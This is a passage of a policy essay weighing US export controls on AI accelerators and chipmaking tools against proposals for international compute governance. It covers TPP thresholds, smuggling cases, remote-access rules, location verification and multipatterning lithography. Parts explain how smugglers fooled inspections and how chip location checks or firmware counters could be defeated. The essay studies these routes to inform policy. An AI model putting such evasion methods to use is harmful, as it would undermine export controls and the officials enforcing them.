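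### If superintelligence is not close

The value of a few months' lead also depends on when dangerous AI arrives. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) argues for looser controls, assuming that superintelligence (AI that substantially surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks) is not close. It takes its framework from an article by Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman, who asked whether progress would accelerate towards superintelligence or plateau for a long time. If it accelerates, they argued, the United States should tighten controls at every layer of the supply chain as far as it can enforce them.

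The Brookings article, published in February 2026, argued that scaling seemed to have reached a plateau, that benchmark gains were modest, and that future progress would come from useful applications. It concluded that strict controls would shut American suppliers out of the top end of the world's largest chip market and that Chinese chips would take their place. As evidence that China could manage without American hardware, it cited GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu that runs on domestic chips and codes about as well as American products.

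Progress did not plateau. METR, which evaluates AI models, tracks the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. That length was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months. These are mostly software tasks, so we can't use the results to predict when superintelligence will arrive, but they are incompatible with the stagnation that Brookings described. The doubts Brookings raised about how well the controls work do not depend on a plateau and still need an answer.

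Faster progress does not settle the case for denying China chips, because short timelines make an agreement with China more valuable as well as a lead over it. The superintelligence argument that Brookings rejects is mainly the strategic one about reaching superintelligence first. Someone who fears the system itself could draw the opposite conclusion from the same measurements. If superintelligence is a few years away and nobody knows how to control it, the most urgent task is to get both countries to stop or slow down, and anything that makes China less willing to negotiate does more harm than it would if there were decades to repair the relationship.

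Long timelines weaken the safety case for denial more clearly. A delay of a year or two has little effect on a danger that is 15 years away, and by then the rival may have built its own supply chain. Some opponents also argue that international norms have usually reserved severe restrictions on civilian trade for states that commit aggression, and that using them against a country that has not done so weakens its incentive to refrain from aggression. Defenders reply that countries routinely refuse to sell fighter aircraft, satellite parts and nuclear technology to competitors. Whether that precedent applies depends on whether chips are more like fighter aircraft or more like oil, and accelerators have some features of both.

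### Designs that would also cover American chips

Several researchers have drafted rules that would apply to any country with enough hardware. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes the two basic methods, which are to control the movement of AI hardware and to change its design so that inspectors can check or limit its use. The proposals combine these methods in different ways, and researchers who think AI is more dangerous ask more of the United States.

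Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, has the shortest list of hardware, covering only state-of-the-art AI chips and the very advanced equipment needed to make them. A new international agency would set safety standards and check whether each country's regulation of frontier AI met them. Member states would refuse to export large quantities of these chips to any country the agency had not certified. Belfield argues that countries could not evade this restriction for long by stockpiling, because chips go out of date quickly.

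The agreement would develop in phases. First, chipmakers and large buyers would report transfers to a registry. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to begin with: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Next, auditors would randomly check that chips were at their registered locations, and the last recorded holder would be responsible for any missing chips. Manufacturers would then add security features to the chips, possibly including a way to verify their location. Members would withhold chips from countries outside the safety regime only in the last phase.

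The United States would have to meet the same standards as other members, including risk assessments before large training runs and perhaps eventually inspections of its largest data centres. Belfield, however, expects the members to be the United States and its allies, because he thinks mutual hostility and fears of espionage will probably keep China out. China could still obtain chips by meeting the standards, an option the present controls do not offer. But if only its rivals write the standards and judge compliance, China has little reason to believe they would ever certify it.

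The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, goes further in its proposal, Plan A. The group's *AI 2040* is a recommendation written as a scenario, in which American and Chinese decisions delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. They would then use sales records and the visibility of large data centres to find an estimated 98.5% of existing chips, and move them to licensed sites where each country's auditors could inspect the other's operations.

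Under the rules in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, chip factories, buyers and data centres would register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips. Any data centre that trained AI would publish basic information, such as the size of its training runs, and prove that it was running the code it claimed. Eventually either government could halt the chips remotely, including those in the other country. Consumer hardware would be exempt unless production grew so much that people could train frontier models on it. Companies could keep training more capable AI, but only up to a ceiling that both governments would raise together.

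The plan assumes that China might hide the missing 1.5% of chips and use them to train military AI, but estimates that gaining a decisive advantage this way would take more than a decade. That gives the two countries time to solve the safety problem before the agreement fails. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that the plan can do without trust, as its supporters claim it can, because each side would still have to trust the initial declarations of compute, the monitoring devices, the inspectors and the people who settle disputes. Friedman also points out that, by the project's own assessment, many of the necessary verification systems don't exist yet. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare, so the disagreement is partly about engineering. But monitoring technology can't give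 a future government a reason to stay in the agreement if it thinks it could win by leaving.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by a MIRI team, is the strictest of the three designs. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Some existing models exceeded the upper limit, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Anyone who owned chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100 accelerators, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in monitored facilities.

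The hardware limit helps enforce the training limit. Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second at 16-bit precision. Running without interruption, they would take two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a single hidden cluster of that size would be a very slow way to break the ban. They would reach 10²² in about a week, so the lower threshold would be much easier to exceed unnoticed.

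Falling compute needs would soon undermine these limits. The MIRI team assumes that the compute needed for a given job falls by a factor of three each year, so a job that needs 16 H100s today would need about five after one year and less than one after three. Inspectors would then have to monitor individual chips, and eventually home computers. For this reason the draft also restricts research into better methods of training AI. It defines advanced chips as those made at 28 nanometres or finer, and its list of chipmaking equipment includes lithography, deposition, etching, measuring, testing and packaging tools.

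China and the United States would be the first two members of the governing council, each with a veto. Both would accept verification, and each could also monitor the other with its own satellites and other intelligence. Only members could own or operate the AI chips and factories that the draft considers dangerous if unsupervised. Export controls would apply mainly to countries outside the agreement, so China could keep a supervised chip industry, while a smaller country that refused to join could not import the machines to start one. The MIRI team acknowledges that the agreement would give up the American technological lead.

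| Regime | Hardware covered | Who faces inspection | Limits on the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| US controls on China | Advanced AI chips, newer HBM and many chipmaking tools | Foreign buyers and users | None on its own AI development |
| Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement | State-of-the-art AI chips and the equipment for them | Chip suppliers and, later, the largest data centres in member states | Must meet the agency's safety standards |
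| AI Futures Project's Plan A | Nearly all AI chips and the factories that make them | Factories, buyers and data centres in both countries | Shared ceiling on capability; China could halt American chips |
| MIRI team's draft | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, AI chip production and the equipment for it | All members, including both superpowers | Ban on training above 10²⁴ operations; limits on research |

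Other proposals would also limit hardware more tightly than any current export control, but would apply those limits to American companies too. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes chip production quotas and hardware that blocks computation beyond a set amount. In the discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement, one contributor to Plan A prefers a variant that would slow AI mainly by heavily restricting the supply of compute, and estimates that this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

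A government that takes a stronger view of the danger can therefore justify restricting more products, but it must also accept more obligations itself. If a cluster is dangerous because nobody knows how to control what its owner might train, it is dangerous in Texas as well as in Shanghai, and most of the largest clusters are American. A government cannot consistently cite the risk of human extinction to keep etching machines from China while leaving its own companies free to train whatever they like. To defend that policy, it would need evidence that its own developers are much safer than their rivals, or a binding commitment to use the lead for safety.

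People who hold the strict view can still reasonably support denying a country chips as a temporary measure while no agreement is available, as long as the restricting government names terms for ending the denial that it would itself accept.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

The AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 is the closest any government has come to licensing AI chips worldwide. It extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to almost every destination, with exceptions that divided countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, faced almost no limits. Countries under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia, faced a presumption of denial, and all other countries were placed in a tier between these two.

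According to the White House fact sheet, each middle-tier country could import the equivalent of about 50,000 advanced chips under the general quota. A government could double its quota by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and security. Companies that met security requirements could apply for "verified end user" status, which allowed much larger purchases, in some cases up to about 320,000 chips over two years. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count towards the quota. That is more than a hundred times the largest cluster the MIRI team would allow outside monitored facilities. The framework also covered model weights, as Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* notes, although it exempted weights that developers had already published.

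The verified-user scheme was fairly close to neutral, because a company could earn access by protecting its chips and models, but the country tiers were not. Poland and Portugal were in the middle tier and Germany and Spain in the top one, although all four belong to the European Union and apply the same AI law. A middle-tier country could raise its quota through an agreement, but there was no published standard for promotion to the top tier. China had no route to access. American companies with the broadest form of verified status had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States, which helped keep the industry at home but did not make any data centre safer. The framework also did not limit the size of American clusters or what their owners could train.

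The Trump administration rescinded the framework in May 2025, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect. The Commerce Department said the framework would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Some of the same methods returned in the January 2026 rule on sales of the H200 to China. As *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes it, chipmakers must vouch for their customers' physical security and have an outside laboratory confirm that the chips are no more powerful than reported. The rule places no such duties on an American company that buys the same chips for a data centre in the United States.

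## Accelerators: where a threshold would fall

The safety case for restriction is strongest for data-centre accelerators, because developers train frontier models almost entirely on them. They are also fairly easy to distinguish from ordinary goods, although a hospital or a bank may run its own AI on the same chips. A government still has to decide how powerful a chip must be before it is restricted, and whether to refuse sales or allow them with conditions.

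### How the rules measure a chip

American rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. Each step is a multiplication followed by an addition, so it counts as two operations. Data sheets usually count both, so TPP is usually the advertised speed multiplied by the bit length. The exporter uses whichever precision gives the highest result and ignores the faster speeds that some chips reach by skipping zeros. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 989 × 16, or 15,824.

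Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic in square millimetres. The H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 19.4.

The Bureau of Industry and Security set the current limits in October 2023. A data-centre chip needs a licence for China if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. A second tier covers weaker chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

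The table applies these formulas to Nvidia's published specifications. Its last column shows how many chips a developer would need to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, if the chips averaged 40% of their peak 16-bit speed.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Chips for a 10²⁶ run | Treatment for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 6.0 | 2,000 | 93,000 | Just above the 2023 limits |
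| H20 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | 196,000 | Just below the 2023 limits; needs a licence since April 2025 |
| H100 | 989 × 16 = 15,824 | 19.4 | 3,350 | 29,000 | Far above the 2023 limits |
| H200 | 989 × 16 = 15,824 | 19.4 | 4,800 | 29,000 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 × 16 = 36,000 | about 22 | 8,000 | 13,000 | Presumption of denial |

The last column shows no obvious gap between safe chips and dangerous ones. A developer could do a frontier run on A100s, which Nvidia launched in 2020, if it could buy, power and connect 93,000 of them. A limit on each chip therefore makes the same run more expensive and harder to organise, but does not rule it out. The total computing power that one developer can assemble matters more than the speed of any single chip.

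### What arithmetic speed leaves out

TPP does not account for memory speed, which can limit how fast a chip runs a language model. Nvidia designed the H20 for China, with about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but faster memory. A language model writes text one small piece, or token, at a time, and for each token the chip must read the model's weights from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H20 can read that much about 57 times a second and an H100 about 48 times, so the H20 can answer a single user faster. The H100 is faster when serving many users at once, because the chip can then use each weight it reads for many calculations.

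A government worried about catastrophe has good reason to care about chips that run models. Developers now train models partly by having them attempt many problems and rewarding the successes, and much of that work is generating text. The number of chips also limits how many copies of a model can work at once, whether on hacking or AI research.

The rules came to cover memory bandwidth in stages. The December 2024 controls on high-bandwidth memory covered stacks sold separately, but not the memory already mounted on an H20. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or the speed of its connections to other chips. The January 2026 rule set a numerical threshold for memory bandwidth alongside the one for TPP.

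### The H20 and H200 decisions

The licence requirement for the H20 led Nvidia to take a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. In July 2025 the administration said it would grant licences after all. In August President Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD would hand over 15% of the revenue from such sales, a fee that did not change what a buyer could do with the chips.

The January 2026 rule allowed case-by-case review of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The Bureau of Industry and Security named two examples, the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The AMD chip has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000, so the bureau seems to have set the limits to fit products already on sale. It did not tie either limit to a level of AI capability.

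A company's shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. Exporters must also arrange the laboratory tests and security checks mentioned earlier, and list any remote users who are in China or seven other places, or whose parent companies are based there. The bureau expected only about 100 extra applications a year.

None of these conditions concerns the models the buyer will train. A company could qualify while planning to publish the weights of a dangerous model, as long as it kept prohibited users off its servers. The cap is also loose because it grows with American purchases. If American customers had bought a million H200s, China could buy 500,000, enough for 17 simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ operations. The bureau wrote that the conditions should keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, which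 would permit China any amount of computing power as long as the United States had at least as much.

According to Faisal, by December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and had told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it had earned $2.4 billion there the previous quarter from less advanced chips.

### Gaming cards, laptops and phones

American limits already cover a consumer product, Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card for gamers. The 2023 rule exempts chips not designed or marketed for data centres only if their TPP is below 4,800, and the RTX 4090's is about 5,280. Nvidia therefore made a slower version for China.

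Counting only arithmetic speed, three of these cards match an H100. A developer would need about 88,000 of them for the run in the table, with much less memory on each card and slow connections between them. At 450 watts each, the cards would draw about 40 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can reliably find AI data centres above about 10 megawatts. Inspectors could therefore probably find a cluster of gaming cards this large, and a rule on large clusters would cover it without any control on the cards themselves.

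Spreading the work across people's homes would be harder to detect but also much harder to do. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports an estimate from the AI Futures Project's Plan A that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers. A government might conscript that many devices, but it could not do so in secret. Slow connections and small memories make ordinary devices far less useful than their raw speed suggests. The same essay puts the largest successful decentralised training run at about 0.1% of frontier scale, and that run used dedicated AI chips in different places.

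These estimates leave little reason to restrict consumer chips now. A restriction would add almost nothing to the control of frontier compute and would burden hundreds of millions of buyers, so it fails on contribution, separability and proportionality. Plan A calls for reconsidering restrictions if production of consumer hardware looked likely to double, which would happen in the mid-2030s at present growth rates. The options would then be to limit output through tradable permits or to have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they could not train AI.

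Better algorithms could bring that date forward. If the compute needed for a given model falls threefold a year, a model that would need 5 to 10% of the world's devices today would need 0.2 to 0.4% in three years. At that pace, a decentralised run of the present size would reach today's frontier in a little over six years, or in three years if the requirement fell tenfold a year. Koopmanschap and Barten leave to further research whether consumer chips could break an agreement. An exemption for these chips is reasonable as long as somebody reviews it every year.

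### Smuggling and Megaspeed

A licence requirement works only if chips stay with their declared buyers. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. If those 140,000 chips were all H100s in one place, they could do almost five training runs of 10²⁶ operations at once. But smuggled chips reach many buyers in small lots, which makes them less useful for frontier training.

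Prosecutors have confirmed that the trade is large, but they have not measured it. The Department of Justice (2026) counts 17 defendants in six investigations since President Trump returned to office. The alleged smuggling is worth billions of dollars. In October 2026 the Department charged the owner of a Californian technology company with smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling*, 2026).

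The court records also show how weak physical inspections can be. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), the compliance team of the server maker Super Micro counted 2,107 servers at a buyer's site in August 2025. With the usual eight accelerators each, they would hold nearly 17,000 chips. Prosecutors allege that the team saw dummy machines and that the real ones had already gone to China. The indictment also describes people using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers on the eve of a Commerce Department inspection. One broker has pleaded guilty, and a co-founder of Super Micro has pleaded not guilty. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant in the case.

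Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, became the best-known case in November 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him, and the press linked the reports to Megaspeed. He returned to the post by the end of the month. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) notes that neither the American nor the Singaporean government has confirmed the intelligence claim.

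For export controls, Megaspeed's purchases matter more. Evertiq cites reporting that the company bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years. That would buy about 120,000 H100s at roughly $40,000 each. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 but did not ask Nvidia for its sales records until May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's site. The Department of Justice then took over the case.

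Singapore's police have examined whether servers shipped through Singapore to Malaysia were then sent elsewhere. In February 2026 they found insufficient evidence of an offence by Megaspeed's former chief executive. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and as of 17 November the United States had neither announced charges nor put the company on the Entity List, according to 黃 (2026), in *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*. Nobody has publicly shown how many of the chips, if any, reached China. Officials still had no clear answer more than two years after they started asking, which is a serious weakness in a policy whose main benefit is a delay of a year or two.

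Smuggling on the scale of the think tank's median estimate weakens the controls considerably but does not cancel them, and they may still have kept China's share of compute small. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from Epoch AI that attribute 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to China, or about 5.5%. Another 3.36 million belong to smaller or unknown owners, and some of those chips could be in China. Even if a third of them were, China's share would be about 11%.

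### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese developer that can rent chips in Malaysia doesn't need to smuggle them. Until recently the rules dealt mostly with where a chip was and who owned it. In June 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that its licence requirements apply to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate, but it let data centres keep using and servicing the chips they already had, as *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) explains.

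A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 goes much further. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Linked data centres count as one. Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company.

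Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. At 40% of their peak speed, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, but only about 39 days to perform 10²⁴, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would allow. The limit's level is therefore sensible on the safety argument, because it doesn't affect ordinary business use and applies well before a customer could train a frontier model. It also counts total compute, which is more closely related to the danger than the speed of one chip. A customer could still rent just under the limit from each of several unrelated providers, although slow connections between them would make a single large training run difficult.

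The rule exempts some commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, which is consistent with a concern about frontier models. Other parts of the rule have less to do with safety. It applies only to customers from particular countries, and it deletes the AI Diffusion Framework's control on model weights, which are what a malicious user would want. It also has economic costs for the countries that host the data centres. *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026) quotes Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, as expecting lower demand for AI computing across South-East Asia. The Malaysian government is considering a law to supervise data centres and their use of powerful chips, which could eventually give inspectors a partner there.

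### A ban, a cap or a conditional sale

Congress is close to adding to these rules. Senator Jim Banks got the AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's defence bill in July, as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported. According to Faisal, the last lawmaker who needed to approve the measure had done so by 4 December, and Congress was expected to release the final defence package within days. The act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported advanced AI chips. Neither bill was law as of 5 December 2026.

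A ban on Blackwell alone would cause little delay. A B200 has about 2.3 times the TPP of an H200, so a developer limited to H200s would need 2.3 times as many chips for the same run. If it could buy the extra chips, the ban would only raise its costs. Otherwise, the delay would be about four months at Epoch AI's best guess for algorithmic progress, or about a year at the slowest of the estimates given earlier. A ban on all accelerators would do more, but it would also stop harmless uses and give Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy from Huawei. The 18-month term would suit a safety policy if Congress set a goal for that period, such as an agreement on inspections, but the reported terms include none.

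A cap on quantity fits the danger better because frontier training depends on total compute. The cap should count the combined TPP of all the chips a developer owns or rents. The H200 rule instead caps each chip model separately as a share of American sales, so a buyer could combine allowances for several models. A cap on total compute would let a university or hospital buy what it needed but would still stop a developer from assembling a frontier cluster, if officials could find out who controlled the chips.

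Location checks would help with that. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a proposal by Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, describes a method that uses functions already on the most advanced chips. A secure server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within five milliseconds can be at most about 500 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem closer. To fake a location, a smuggler would have to extract the secret key from each chip and have a device in the right place reply for it. Disconnecting the chip is much easier, but officials would notice that it had stopped replying. Burga proposes looser export limits for chips with such features.

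This would have made the missing Super Micro servers much harder to conceal. It would not show who was using a chip remotely or what they were training, so it would do little about rented compute. Burga also advises against relying on it for sales to China, because a government with physical access to thousands of chips could defeat the protections. It could also cause diplomatic friction. In July 2025 China's internet regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking when it summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained "backdoors", which Nvidia denied. Nvidia has since moved some way towards monitoring on its own initiative. Faisal reports that it will require foreign companies that rent out its chips to install software that can track processors for US government audits.

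Supervised use goes further than location checks, but the technology is less mature. Ansari notes that the H100 already counts its operations, and that engineers could adapt the counters to enforce a licensed maximum. But the owner can reach the counters through the chip's firmware, so Ansari considers them the weakest design against a hostile user. A seller who used them in China today would mostly be trusting the buyer not to tamper with them.

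That difficulty makes it attractive to refuse chip sales but offer monitored cloud access, as proposed earlier. The provider keeps control of the chips, whereas nobody can recall an H200 once it is in Shenzhen. Ansari describes a scheme in which providers add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the total approaches a limit, without looking at the customer's data or code. The main weakness is that customers can divide their work among providers who do not share records. Chinese companies would also have to trust an American provider with their models and accept that the US government could end the service at any time, so some would still choose Huawei's chips.

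Under the January rule, an H200 bound for a data centre in China gets case-by-case review, but the same chip bound for a Chinese company's data centre in a third country faces a presumption of denial. If the aim were to monitor what developers train, the second sale would often be safer, because a cooperative host government could let inspectors in. The November rule could support monitored access if the bureau granted licences to data centres that checked their customers and reported large training runs. Such a licence would restrict conduct, and a Chinese developer could meet its terms.

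The safety argument therefore best supports a limit on total data-centre compute, with location checks on exported chips and monitored access above the limit. Refusing exports outright is easier to defend for large clusters in countries that will not admit inspectors, because the milder methods do not yet work there. The limit in the November rule would be a reasonable starting point for reporting if it also applied to American developers.

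## Lithography and other chipmaking tools

A ban on accelerators gains little time if the buyer's own factories can make them, so there is a safety reason to restrict lithography machines too. But the same machine can print chips for cars or for AI data centres, and the buyer can decide which after delivery.

### Three kinds of lithography machine

A lithography machine projects the image of a patterned plate, called a mask, onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive material. One exposure can print parallel lines only so close together. Measured from the start of one line to the start of the next, the limit is:

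spacing = 2 × *k* × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light reaches the wafer, and immersion machines use water to increase it. The factor *k* depends on how well engineers control the process and cannot go below 0.25. The table uses that minimum, and real factories do slightly worse.

| | EUV | Immersion DUV | Dry DUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelength | 13.5 nm | 193 nm | 193 nm or longer |
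| Numerical aperture | 0.33 on most machines | 1.35 | up to 0.93 |
| Closest spacing in one exposure | 20 nm | 71 nm | 104 nm |
| Main use | Finest layers of leading chips | Mature chips; fine layers of some advanced ones | Mature chips; coarse layers of advanced ones |
| Makers | ASML | ASML, with about 90% of shipments, and Nikon | ASML, Nikon and others |

EUV light is hard to make and direct. In *The Lithography Loophole* (April 2026), Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, describe a laser that vaporises 50,000 droplets of tin a second to produce it. Almost every material absorbs the light, so the machine steers it with mirrors instead of lenses. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts and costs $150 million to $400 million. AEI puts the price of an immersion machine at roughly $55 million to $80 million.

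### Printing a 7-nanometre chip on a 28-nanometre machine

Despite the name, the closest wires on a 28-nanometre chip are about 90 nanometres apart, so an immersion machine can print them in one exposure. They are about 40 nanometres apart on a 7-nanometre chip and about 30 on a 5-nanometre chip, so a factory using an immersion machine has to build up the pattern in stages.

A lithography machine can print lines closer together than a single exposure allows by splitting the pattern between two masks. The machine exposes every second line, an etching tool cuts those lines into a hard layer, and the machine then exposes the remaining lines in the gaps. The second exposure has to land within a few nanometres of its intended position. Engineers call this accuracy overlay, and a machine with poor overlay is of little use for advanced chips even if its image is sharp.

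The other common method needs only one exposure for the lines and leaves the rest to other tools:

1. The lithography machine prints lines 80 nanometres apart.
2. A deposition tool covers them with a thin, even film.
3. An etching tool removes the film from the flat surfaces, which leaves a thin wall on each side of every line.
4. A second etch removes the original lines. Each has left two walls, so the walls are 40 nanometres apart.
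5. The factory etches the pattern of the walls into the layer below, then uses further exposures to cut the new lines to length.

Repeating steps 2 to 4 halves the spacing again, to 20 nanometres, which is fine enough for a 5-nanometre chip. The factory can use the same immersion machine that printed the car chip, but it needs more masks, more machine time and much more etching and deposition.

According to AEI, a modern 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps. A factory without EUV has to expose about a dozen of the most critical layers two to four times. AEI estimates that each wafer takes 1.5 to 2 times as many machine-hours as it would at TSMC with EUV.

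Extra exposures also reduce the yield, the share of chips that work. If each critical exposure has a 98% chance of leaving a given chip undamaged, 78% of chips survive 12 exposures and 48% survive 36.

### What the penalty costs

AEI cites estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40 to 50% more than TSMC's and that as few as 20% of the chips it produces work. If the extra cost is per wafer, the low yield raises the cost of each working chip far more than the higher wafer cost does. If TSMC charges $17,000 for a 5-nanometre wafer that holds 80 large AI chips, and 70% of them work, each working chip costs TSMC's customer about $300. With a 45% higher wafer cost and a 20% yield, a working chip from SMIC would cost about $1,540, five times as much.

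That would ruin a company selling cheap phones, but it matters much less for accelerators. Two such chips would add about $3,100 to the cost of a product that can sell for tens of thousands of dollars, and a government that wants its own supply may pay the difference. The penalty affects how many chips SMIC can make more than whether Huawei can afford them.

Estimates of that output have risen. Chris McGuire, who helped write the controls in government and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote in his testimony to Congress, *Protecting the Foundation* (2025), that China was probably making "some" 7-nanometre AI chips and could not make anything better at scale. Five months later, AEI thought China's machines could almost certainly print the 1.6 million AI chips that Huawei wanted for 2026.

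These are bare chips, or dies, and Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerator contains two of them. Using them all in 910Cs would give Huawei 800,000 accelerators, as many as it reportedly shipped in 2025. Most of the 2025 accelerators used dies that TSMC had made before sanctions stopped the supply, so the 2026 target would mainly replace a shrinking stockpile with Chinese production.

Both sources still put China far behind. AEI estimates China's capacity at 1 to 2% of the American-led supply chain's. McGuire expected Huawei's best chip to fall from 20% of the power of Nvidia's best to 4% by the end of 2027. This is good news for a strategist, but someone worried about catastrophe would also consider the total computing power of 800,000 accelerators. An Ascend 910C is roughly four-fifths as fast as an H100, so they would equal about 640,000 H100s, enough for 22 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶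 operations.

### How many accelerators one machine can support

The AEI report gives enough information to estimate how much AI hardware one immersion machine could help produce. The machines that ASML mostly sold to China in 2024 print 275 to 330 wafers an hour. At the lower speed, a machine that never stopped would complete 2.4 million exposures a year. The calculation is then:

accelerators = exposures a year × share of time in use ÷ exposures per wafer × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per accelerator

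| Input | Central value | Basis | Range tried | Accelerators a year across the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers an hour | 275 | AEI | 275 to 330 | 460,000 to 550,000 |
| Share of the year at full speed | 60% | Assumption | 40% to 80% | 310,000 to 610,000 |
| Immersion exposures per wafer | 50 | Assumption, from AEI's layer counts | 104 to 36 | 220,000 to 640,000 |
| Dies per wafer | 80 | Assumption: a die of 665 mm² | 63 to 126 | 360,000 to 730,000 |
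| Yield | 40% | Assumption; AEI's low figure for 5 nm is 20% | 20% to 70% | 230,000 to 810,000 |
| Dies per accelerator | 2 | Ascend 910C | Fixed | |

With the central values, one machine prints 28,800 wafers a year, which hold 2.3 million dies. About 920,000 of the dies work, enough for 460,000 accelerators. The number of exposures ranges from 36, if only the dozen critical layers need immersion and each takes three exposures, to 104, if the factory prints every layer on an immersion machine.

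Yield changes the result more than any other technical input, but the calculation also assumes that the machine is used only for AI chips. If accelerators took up only 5% of its time, it would support 23,000 a year, and if it printed only car chips, it would support none. This share matters more than any of the machine's specifications, and officials cannot determine it from them.

The result is an upper limit on what lithography allows. A real factory spreads the work over many machines, and it also needs memory, packaging and other tools. The central values here give 2.6 million 7-nanometre wafers a year for the 90 or so immersion machines Chinese buyers acquired in 2024, which is consistent with AEI's estimate that those machines could support several million.

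On these assumptions, Huawei would need about two immersion machines to meet its whole 2026 target, or about 14 with the most pessimistic value for every input. China has several hundred. AEI calls making processor chips the most consequential limit on China's AI hardware. If that is right, the shortage is probably in working chips and the other tools, because China has plenty of lithography machines. This matters for judging every rule that stops new sales.

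### Three possible rules

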